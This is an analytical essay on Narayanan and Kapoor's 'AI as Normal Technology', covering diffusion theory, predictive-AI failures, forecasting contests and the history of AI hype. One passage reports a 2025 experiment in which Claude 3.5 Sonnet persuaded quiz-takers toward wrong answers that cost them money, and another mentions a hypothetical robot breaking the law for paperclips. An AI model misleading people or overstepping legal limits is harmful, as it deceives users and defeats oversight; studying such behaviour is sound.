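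The essay's link to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg probably comes through Ding, who says in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that his account of general-purpose technologies draws mainly on their work and on a 2005 book by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. He also uses Comin and Hobijn's research on how long technologies take to reach different countries. In the *Asia Policy* reviews, the historian Victor Seow recognised the influence of David Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old*, a history of the technologies people use rather than the ones they have just invented, and Ding confirmed this influence.

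Ding and David both use the rebuilding of factories around electric motors as an example of slow diffusion. When Narayanan and Kapoor cite both writers for the claim that diffusion takes decades, they are partly citing the same history twice, so Ding adds less independent evidence than the notes might suggest.

### Ding and the other camp

The essay describes two entrenched camps, one worried about superintelligence and the other sceptical of catastrophic risk. Ding doesn't fit neatly into either. He began writing about AI at Oxford, where in 2018 he published *Deciphering China's AI Dream* with the Future of Humanity Institute, founded by Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. Ding later wrote about electricity, AI and military power with Allan Dafoe, who had led the institute's research on AI governance. In 2023 he wrote "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" with Jenny Xiao and Helen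 Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board.

Unsurprisingly, this theory found readers on both sides. People who fear superintelligence often want AI companies to slow down, and one of the most common replies is that China would then win. If Ding is right that national advantage comes from decades of adoption, being a few months behind with a new model does a country little harm, and it can be more cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also play down the race, but they argue that a country that adopts AI carelessly will mostly suffer the accidents itself.

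Ding's connection with Oxford means that some of the scholarship behind Narayanan and Kapoor's view developed among people whose conclusions they reject. It doesn't show that Ding shared Bostrom's fears, and Narayanan and Kapoor could use Ding's account of diffusion without accepting anyone's view of superintelligence.

### Relative power and the speed of AI

Ding's theory is about which country benefits more, so it doesn't predict how quickly either will benefit. If one country takes 30 years to spread a technology through its economy and its rival takes 40, the faster country gains an advantage. It would also gain one if the figures were three years and four, though for a shorter time.

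Ding expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, and he told ChinaTalk that past advances often needed four or five. He bases this on the historical record, not on his argument about national power, which itself partly depends on slow diffusion. A country that didn't invent a technology needs time to train engineers and overtake the one that did. If AI could transform an economy within two or three years, the first country to have it might gain a lead that better schools elsewhere could not undo, and something closer to leading-sector theory would be true. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore cite Ding's histories as examples of slow diffusion, but his theory doesn't give them a separate reason to expect it.

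The old timetable also may not apply to AI. The ChinaTalk host, Jordan Schneider, suggested that a new technology now enters an economy with national markets and plenty of venture capital already in place. In the *Asia Policy* discussion, Wei and Solingen asked whether AI might be different because it replaces workers and so becomes the main force behind its own spread. Ding didn't take up the question in his reply, though it concerns a central claim of his theory, that the scarce resource is people who can fit a general technology to a particular business. Where AI can do that work itself, a shortage of engineers will slow adoption less, and a country's advantage in training them will be worth less.

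Ding (2023) also limited the theory's scope, telling the US Senate's intelligence committee that it applies to economic competition and explains less about other ways AI could affect national security. A single breakthrough might matter a great deal in war, even if most businesses took decades to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, so their argument has the same limit.

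### Governments adopt the idea

Drezner doubted that politicians would act on Ding's theory. The benefits may come decades after a government pays for them, and Drezner thought the book ignored the people who lose when a technology spreads. Wei and Solingen cited the Trump administration's and Congress's efforts to block renewable energy as an example of losers, or their allies, fighting back. Ding agreed that the politics are difficult. Support for one glamorous industry creates a small group of grateful companies, while the gains from wider training go to people across the economy who may never notice the policy. He still thought long-term investment was possible, and cited the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American semiconductor manufacturing.

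Both governments have since put adoption near the centre of their plans for AI. In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" initiative to bring AI into scientific research, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It set targets of more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It wants China to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

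The White House had published America's AI Action Plan a month earlier. It identified slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, as a bottleneck, and proposed more training for workers and places where companies could test AI under lighter regulation. But it also described AI as a race that America must win and called for tighter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips. Officials evidently thought they could spread AI at home while keeping the best of it from China. Ding objects that the second aim can damage the first, for instance when the United States turns away Chinese students who would have become AI engineers there.

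These policies show that governments now consider diffusion important, but not that they got the idea from Ding. They also don't show how fast AI will spread. China's timetable is far shorter than the decades that Ding and the essay predict, but a government can set a target and miss it. In his *Asia Policy* review, Seow asked what counts as successful uptake, and by whose measure. The answer determines what reaching a target like 70% would mean. If officials count devices and subscriptions, a company could help China reach it by installing an AI assistant on every computer, even if its employees never changed how they worked.

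## What did the authors conclude from the failures of predictive AI?

Before they wrote about the history of technology, Narayanan and Kapoor spent years studying software that predicts what individual people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. They found that it seldom worked as well as its sellers promised. Several assumptions in their 2025 essay go back to this research. They assume that safety concerns slow adoption where errors have serious consequences, that AI can do less than its test scores suggest, and that chance limits how well anyone can predict some events. They also think that nobody can give a meaningful probability of an AI catastrophe.

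### From a talk to a book

In a 2019 talk at MIT, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, Narayanan sorted uses of AI into three rough groups. Perception tasks, such as recognising faces or turning speech into text, were improving fast because each has a right answer that a system can learn from examples. Software that automates human judgement, such as a filter for hate speech, would always make some mistakes, because reasonable people disagree about the right decision. Narayanan called the third group, predicting social outcomes, "fundamentally dubious". One company claimed to assess job applicants from their body language and speech patterns in a 30-second video, ignoring what they said. Narayanan thought its product was little more than a random number generator.

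People downloaded the slides tens of thousands of times, and the response led to the book, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*. Between the slides and the book, Narayanan taught a course at Princeton with the sociologist Matthew Salganik. In their course notes, *Limits to prediction*, Narayanan and Salganik (2020) asked whether the limits would disappear as datasets grew and computers improved. They offered hypotheses and said they did not agree on everything.

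Narayanan and Salganik drew a distinction that explains the three groups in the talk. Software that recognises a cat in a photograph works backwards from an effect to its cause, which is not really prediction because the cat was there before the photograph. Predicting whether a tenant will lose their home means working forwards, and chance events accumulate before the outcome. The two researchers therefore expected forward problems to be harder in general, though they offered this only as a rule of thumb.

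The 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* treats predictive and generative AI separately. It uses "predictive AI" to mean systems that estimate what will happen to people so that an organisation can decide how to treat them. A user can often see that a chatbot's answer is wrong, but an employer who rejects an applicant on a computer's advice never learns whether that applicant would have done the job well. In *How to spot real value in AI*, Murray summarised the book's argument that some tools in hiring, lending and criminal justice do not work, while others do what their makers claim. Tools that work can also cause harm. Narayanan had warned in 2019 that face recognition was worrying because it was accurate.

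### How predictable is a life?

The best evidence that social outcomes are hard to predict comes from the Fragile Families Challenge. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, published in 2020 by Salganik and more than a hundred co-authors, describes the challenge, which used a long-running study of American children born around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Competitors received almost 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Competitors could see the real outcomes for half the families, and the organisers kept back most of the rest for the final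 test.

They scored the entries with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's total squared error ÷ the total squared error from guessing the average for everyone)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that learns nothing useful scores 0. Narayanan said most people's intuition was between 0.5 and 0.8. The best of the 160 teams reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers had also built a simple regression, a standard statistical formula, from only four variables, and it did almost as well as the best entries. Three of the variables described the mother, and the fourth was usually an earlier measure of the same outcome. The teams also tended to make their largest errors on the same families, whatever methods they used.

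Narayanan gave a similar example from criminal justice. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It used up to 137 pieces of information and was right 65% of the time. A regression that used only age and the number of previous offences was right 67% of the time, a difference within the margins of error.

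Narayanan and Salganik suggested several causes for these failures. An accident or a lottery win can change a life without warning. A small piece of bad luck can also have large effects, as when an eviction leads to a lost job and then to worse. Some important facts are missing from the data. For example, landlords vary a lot in how readily they evict people, but a survey of tenants will not record this. There may also be too few families to train a better model, and researchers can't create more of them.

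These causes matter because "irreducible error" can mean two things. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor define it as unavoidable error from the inherent randomness of what is being predicted. Researchers also use the term for error that no method can remove with the data available. The Fragile Families Challenge is strong evidence of irreducible error only in the second sense. Competitors had about 2,100 families to learn from, with six times as many variables as families, and they knew very little about the landlords. The challenge doesn't show whether a larger or different dataset would have allowed much better predictions.

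### Why good scores mislead

Many published studies report good predictions of social outcomes, even though such predictions tend to be poor. Kapoor and Narayanan investigated one cause of this discrepancy in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). Leakage occurs when a model learns from information that it won't have in real use, or that reveals the answers to its test. For instance, researchers might put scans of the same patient in both the training data and the test data.

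Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. They then examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex machine learning seemed to do far better than ordinary regression. They could check the data and code of four papers that made this claim, and they found leakage in all four. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better than decades-old regression methods.

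The 294 papers don't show how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for fields where somebody had already found it. But leakage usually makes a model look better than it is, and researchers have less reason to look for a mistake when the results are good.

Leakage also affected a product that hospitals were using. The medical software company Epic sold a tool meant to warn doctors early about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested the tool on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and reported the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They calculated how often it gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76–83%, but they found 63%. At the hospital's chosen alert level, the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only about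 one alert in eight was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the failure to one variable, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Since doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, the tool could score well in testing by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected it, which is no use as an early warning. Wong and colleagues found that only 7% of patients with sepsis were both flagged by the tool and given antibiotics late. They didn't measure how much of the failure came from the antibiotics variable.

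A test without leakage can also measure the wrong thing, which is a problem of construct validity. COMPAS supposedly predicts whether people will commit crimes, but its developers could only check it against arrests, so it may partly predict whom the police will arrest. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same criticism of tests of generative AI. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling, more than the practical skills of a lawyer. It is easy to test whether AI can sort legal enquiries by subject, because there are right answers. Written court filings are much harder to score, although automating the writing of them would change the profession much more.

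The same problem affects forecasts about AI. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 at 95%, but the question defined parity as performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought policymakers could learn very little from it.

This part of their argument applies to generative AI better than the evidence about life outcomes does, because any kind of software can have a misleading test. Microsoft's developers apparently did not expect people to hold long conversations with the Bing chatbot, which became erratic when they did. But a system may be capable even if its test was poor, so somebody has to measure its ability in another way.

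### Does safety keep old models in use?

*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Angelina Wang, Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Narayanan, describes seven flaws, the first of which is that even an accurate prediction can be a poor basis for a decision. Courts use software to predict which defendants will miss their trial, and may keep those people in jail. But some defendants miss court because they have no childcare, and paying for it might solve the problem without any prediction.

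Wang and colleagues also found that developers often predict something easy to measure instead of what they care about, and train models on data from people unlike those the models will be used on. Accuracy is limited and differs between groups. People have little chance to challenge a decision, and some will change their behaviour to get a better score. The researchers examined eight of the roughly 50 applications in detail, including COMPAS, and concluded that these criticisms applied to all eight. They thought redesigning the software would not easily fix these problems.

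In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor used the list as evidence of slow diffusion, because most of the applications relied on regression with a few hand-picked variables and none used transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. They said safety was a major reason for the delay, because complex models are harder to understand and developers can't foresee everything that might go wrong.

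Their earlier work suggests a simpler explanation: organisations kept using regression because the newer methods had no relative advantage, in Rogers's terms, and would have done so even if mistakes had been harmless. If two variables can predict rearrest as well as 137 can, a court gains nothing from a more complicated model. In 2019, Narayanan recommended simple scoring rules, such as the penalty points on a driving licence, because they were usually just as accurate and much easier to understand.

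Law and cost may have mattered too. American lenders must tell applicants why they were refused credit, which is easier with a short formula. Many agencies already collect the few variables they need and would have to pay for more data. Some have probably kept an old model because nobody had a strong reason to replace it. Wang and colleagues listed what organisations used but did not test why, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the causes of the delay need more research.

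Researchers could separate these causes by studying tasks where mistakes are serious and complex methods clearly work better, such as reading some medical scans. If hospitals still avoid the better method, safety, law or cost must be the reason. If they adopt it quickly, much of the slow adoption elsewhere probably happens because complex methods offer no advantage there.

Epic's sepsis tool fits the essay's argument poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor present its error as the kind that is hard to catch in complex models, but according to Wong and colleagues, the tool was a form of regression and hundreds of American hospitals were already using it. A bad choice of variable can ruin a simple model too. The hospitals had also adopted a tool for a life-threatening condition before anyone outside the company had tested it thoroughly. This is good evidence that organisations should be more careful,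 but it hardly shows that safety concerns keep poor systems out.

Self-driving cars are better evidence for the essay's claim, because a better system was plainly worth having and safety did slow its development. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developers needed more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so they could let each version drive only a little more widely than the last.

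### Can anyone estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They said a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The first two are to look at similar past events, as a car insurer does, and to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers combine both for asteroids: they observe thousands of small impacts and calculate how often a large one should occur. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, because nothing like it has happened and nobody has a reliable theory of how people might lose control of AI.

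That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI specialists and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the general forecasters. A quarter of the specialists put the risk at 12% or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought that forecasters' track records, which people usually use to decide whom to trust, were no help with very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another is equally good but never gives a probability below some minimum ε, say 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, their average scores differ by roughly ε². Chance variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two apart takes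 about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million when ε is 1%.

This calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, spread evenly over all probabilities. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand forecasts should usually be enough to identify the better one. So it is sometimes possible to detect someone who exaggerates small risks. The stronger objection is that skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

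In a reply titled *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of Metaculus defended stating probabilities as numbers. People interpret words such as "negligible" very differently, while numbers show how much they disagree and whether new evidence has changed their minds. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They had raised it to 70% by 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion, when some commentators still insisted that Russia would not attack. Hickman also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor were making a forecast themselves when they said that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. It is hard to know that a policy would increase a risk nobody can estimate.

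Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want the state to limit others' freedom have to justify doing so. This is a political principle, and someone could accept everything they say about probabilities and still prefer caution. Hickman's Ukraine example doesn't fully answer their argument either, because there have been many invasions and military build-ups to learn from.

The failures of predictive AI only indirectly support the argument that AI catastrophe is hard to predict. Competitors in the Fragile Families Challenge predicted badly even with thousands of similar families to learn from, whereas AI catastrophe has no similar cases. But the two arguments developed together. Salganik commented on a draft of the 2024 essay, and students in the Princeton course on prediction gave feedback on the paper behind it.

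### From life outcomes to general AI

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor go further than the earlier research and predict that AI will greatly surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. Chess is one of them because speed matters so much. They think irreducible error leaves little room to do better than people in many other tasks, including forecasting and persuasion.

The Fragile Families Challenge showed that complex models could do little better than a simple one, but not that people were near the limit of predictive accuracy. In notes to his 2019 slides, Narayanan wrote that simple formulas often predict better than experienced experts, because people are inconsistent. Two experts may judge the same case differently, and so may one expert on different days. If that is right, individual experts make errors that software can avoid. Teams are more consistent because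 their members' errors partly cancel out, which may be why the essay stresses teams.

The competitors also had to work with a fixed set of data, whereas a language model with internet access can look for more. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how its system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Better research can remove errors that come from not knowing something already public, though it can't reveal a scandal that hasn't happened yet.

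Many important tasks don't involve predicting the future. A mathematical proof is either valid or not, and de Neufville notes that language models have now solved important open problems in mathematics. Writing software and finding security flaws involve much less chance than predicting a teenager's grades. The failures of predictive AI are therefore a good reason to doubt a product that claims to identify future criminals, but they are weak evidence of a limit on AI's abilities in mathematics or programming.

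### Can AI beat human forecasters?

The essay's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters is unusually easy to test. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it didn't. If the true chance of an event is p and someone forecasts q, their average score over many such events will be:

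p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning and a forecaster says 60%. The forecaster's expected score is 0.22, the sum of 0.21 and 0.01. Better judgement could remove the 0.01, but the 0.21 is irreducible unless somebody finds new information that changes the 70%. In real contests nobody knows the true probability, so nobody can tell how much of a good forecaster's error is irreducible.

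The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems predict future events and compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). If progress continued at the same rate, AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

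Earlier claims that AI was as good as superforecasters came mostly from tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own contests and other research, explains why such tests are unreliable. The outcome may be in a model's training data, or the model may find a later news article while searching. Kapoor and Narayanan found the same kind of leakage in research on civil wars.

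Metaculus avoids the problem by using questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into a team forecast and compares it with a team forecast from the ten best AI systems, or bots. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Contest | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
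|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus used 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in three months. The professionals did better on 64% of them, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that only four did by summer.

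A little earlier, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result. It listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often call for judgement about unusual events.

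Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had answered in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update their answers, and Good Judgment considers discussion and updating essential to how they work. It also doubted that ForecastBench's questions were the sort that matter to decision-makers, an objection about construct validity. The institute had itself warned that the comparison was becoming less reliable, and planned to ask superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

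Another difficulty is that forecasters on ForecastBench could see the prediction platforms' own probabilities. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the probabilities the forecasters had seen. In 442 cases, the forecasters would have done better to copy those probabilities. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Dominus found no forecaster who had clearly improved on the platforms' probabilities. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

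Two such different forecasters may have ended up at about the same level because both were near a limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But on about half of these questions the platform's probability was within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little room to do better. AI systems may also have happened to be passing the human level when Dominus made the comparison. De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks it is close to them and still has room to improve. For example, some systems still can't read certain web pages, which developers should be able to fix.

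The prediction has therefore not been disproved so far. No live contest has shown AI to be clearly better than a team of trained people, and relatively few of the contests' questions are about elections or wars. But AI went from far behind to roughly level in about a year, and the contests show no clear sign that it will stop improving just above human performance. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028.

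Even then, people might disagree about whether Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong, because they allow the human team to use simple automated tools. Professional forecasters already use AI. In a study of 991 people, described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, an assistant based on the older model GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. If the human team's tool can do most of the research and suggest a probability, we can't learn much about human ability from a draw between that team and AI.

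### The prediction about persuasion

The essay makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise earlier tests of persuasion because participants had little to lose. Some only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others decided whether to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

An experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, published as a preprint in May 2025, came closer. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human volunteer tried to persuade quiz-takers to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The volunteers could earn a bonus for success, but the model was more persuasive, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz-takers money.

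This counts somewhat against the prediction, but the volunteers were not trained persuaders and the sums were small. The quiz-takers also thought they were choosing the right answer. It is easier to mislead someone about a fact than to get them to do something they know will hurt them, such as handing over a password against their employer's rules. It is unclear from the essay whether the prediction covers misleading people about facts. If it does, AI may not need extraordinary powers of persuasion to do harm, because fraudsters already do plenty of harm with ordinary lies.

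## What did the view take from earlier criticism of AI hype?

Sceptics have long said that AI researchers promise too much too soon, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints about misleading tests belong to this tradition. "AI as Normal Technology" cites one of the oldest examples, a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. The four hoped that a "2-month, 10-man" effort would bring significant progress towards machine intelligence.

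According to the essay, AI's pioneers had just built programmable machines and felt that only the software was missing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who now think AI needs only more computing power or better agents are making the same mistake. They see a similar pattern in benchmarks. Each one looks like the final step until researchers solve it, discover its limitations, and design another.

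### Springs and winters

The fullest history among the essay's sources is by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes a field that swings between "AI springs" of confidence and investment and "AI winters", when both disappear. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple forerunner of today's neural networks, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious one day. Two years later Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

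In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only a narrow range of problems. The British and American governments then commissioned reports on AI's prospects, including James Lighthill's 1973 report in Britain. Both reports were so negative that funding fell sharply in the two countries.

Funding for AI returned in the early 1980s. Companies built "expert systems", programs that apply rules written by human specialists. Japan invested heavily in Fifth Generation computing, and the United States responded with its own programme. But expert systems failed in unfamiliar situations, because the specialists relied on common sense that they had never thought to write down. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in 1984 that if expectations ran too high, start-ups would fail and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. The second AI winter began about five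 years later. When Mitchell finished a PhD in 1990, Mitchell was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't mention AI winters in the essay, which makes sense because research slows down in a winter, whereas they argue that AI's effects will be gradual even if research advances quickly. The winters are also an awkward precedent for sceptics. The optimists had the timing badly wrong, but so did people who concluded that neural networks had no future. Researchers twice lost interest in neural networks, which are now the basis of nearly everything AI can do.

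### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell blames the cycle partly on four mistaken ideas about intelligence. The first is that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Reporters and companies described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 this way. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell thinks common sense has always been the obstacle between narrow and general ability.

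People also wrongly assume that the tasks they find hard are the ones that are hard for machines, because they see, walk and talk without noticing the effort. The reverse is often true, an observation known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Machines learned to play chess and Go before they could cross a busy pavement. When researchers at Google DeepMind called Go one of the most challenging domains, the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades would be much harder for a computer.

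The third fallacy is to treat the name of a program or test as evidence that a machine has the ability it describes. In 1976 McDermott complained about programmers who gave part of a program a name like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood. Mitchell makes the same point about tests. When a system beats people on a "reading comprehension" benchmark, newspapers report that computers read better than people. But the system may have found statistical shortcuts in the questions, in which case it would do badly on a different kind of text.

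Mitchell last criticizes the idea that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a big enough computer with the right software would be intelligent. She cites research suggesting that human thought depends on having a body, emotions and a social life. This also makes her doubt Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", an imagined superintelligence that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. She finds it odd to suppose that a machine could be brilliant at everything else and have no common sense about what its owners wanted.

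Narayanan and Kapoor cite four of Mitchell's works, including a 2019 newspaper article against fear of superintelligent AI. They apparently cite *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* to support their remark that confusion about benchmarks has driven hype about imminent economic change, a point closest to the third fallacy. They reach a similar conclusion to Mitchell's about the paperclip maximizer, but they argue from how organisations behave rather than from the nature of intelligence. They argue that a robot that broke the law to fetch paperclips quickly would be switched off long before anyone gave it control of something important.

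Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Mitchell about the first fallacy, the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. Their essay describes progress in computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each rung lets people get a computer to do new tasks with less programming. This is the sort of continuum Mitchell distrusts, although they warn that one apparent step may turn out to be many.

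### How hype works, and who spreads it

None of the writing on hype discussed here appears in the essay's notes. It resembles the essay in places, and some of it influenced the wider debate that Narayanan and Kapoor were part of.

The best-known model of hype is the research firm Gartner's hype cycle, in which expectations of a new technology rise sharply to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rise gently as people learn what it is good for. Most technologies don't follow this path. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts for 2000 to 2016 and found only a handful of technologies that had moved along the curve as expected. *The Economist* estimated in August 2024 that about a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. An investor could therefore predict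 very little about AI's future from disappointment with it.

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology affect its development, whether or not the promises come true. For example, a laboratory promises a breakthrough, a funder pays for it, and rival laboratories feel they must promise the same or fall behind. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that hype always benefits some people at the expense of others, and that a few charismatic leaders are much better placed to create it than anyone else. Thais (2024) points out in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that researchers produce hype too, and that it can narrow what they study as well as mislead regulators. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) attributes much of the confusion to describing software in human terms, a complaint close to McDermott's older one.

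Narayanan and Kapoor report an example of this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. People in charge of AI strategy in various industries already thought much as they did, but had begun to doubt their own plans because of the hype, and the original essay reassured them. These conversations are anecdotes, but they suggest that the essay, like the promises it criticises, can help to bring about what it predicts, because a manager who expects change to take decades will probably plan for decades.

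Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, defines "criti-hype" as criticism that both depends on and adds to the hype it attacks. For example, someone who warns that software will read and manipulate everyone's emotions has accepted the seller's claim that it can read emotions. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot work as advertised, cites Vinsel's definition and contrasts such "wishful worries" with the "actual agonies" of real products. According to the paper, early drafts of the EU's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, but campaigners for a ban on emotion-reading software got the act refocused on the harm such products actually do.

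Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to talk of AI catastrophe. Vinsel later widened the complaint in a 2024 piece, summarised in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, which criticised scholars for studying whichever new technology is fashionable instead of the technologies that are hurting people now.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't cite Vinsel, but *To Be, Or Not To Be?* cites them beside the passage on wishful worries, so critics of this kind were reading their work. Their rejection of the superintelligence worldview is somewhat similar in spirit to this criticism. The charge of criti-hype may explain why a company likes to hear that its product is dangerously powerful, but it doesn't establish whether the product is. A strict follower of Vinsel could also object to their essay because it compares AI to electricity in its second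 sentence and accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

### Exaggerated abilities or delayed effects?

Much of this criticism combines the claim that AI can do less than its promoters say with the claim that its effects on society come long after its abilities, however fast those abilities grow. The two claims are independent, since AI might be as capable as advertised and still take thirty years to change the economy.

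A famous failed forecast in medicine shows how easily they get mixed up. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places, about 1,200. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

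The essay leaves radiology out, but Narayanan used it as a case study in the World Bank slides, which describe the profession as projected to grow for decades. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, because the growth doesn't seem to come from any task at which researchers have found that radiologists outperform AI. On this reading, Hinton's mistake was to infer the future of a profession from the abilities of a program, whereas sceptics usually treat his forecast as an exaggeration of what AI could do.

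That may overstate what the software can do. Researchers may have failed to identify what radiologists do better, and a system that matches radiologists on test images can do worse on scans from another hospital, much as Epic's sepsis tool did. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans, so the profession could grow because the technology works. The forecast was plainly wrong about jobs, but its failure is weaker evidence about the software's abilities and weaker still about other occupations.

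Narayanan and Kapoor make both claims in their 2025 essay. They argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice and that agents are too unreliable for much real work, but also that their case for slow effects would hold even if progress in methods could be "arbitrarily sped up". Five months later, in the guide, they relied almost entirely on the second claim. They told readers disappointed by GPT-5 that a weak release was no reason to agree with them, because the essay predicts slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly".

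Narayanan and Kapoor didn't regard GPT-5 as a failure. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. GPT-5 chose automatically when to use such a model, and their use rose dramatically. OpenAI had therefore done the kind of work that Narayanan and Kapoor think matters most, getting people to use abilities that already exist. "Don't let the title fool you into thinking we are AI skeptics", they wrote.

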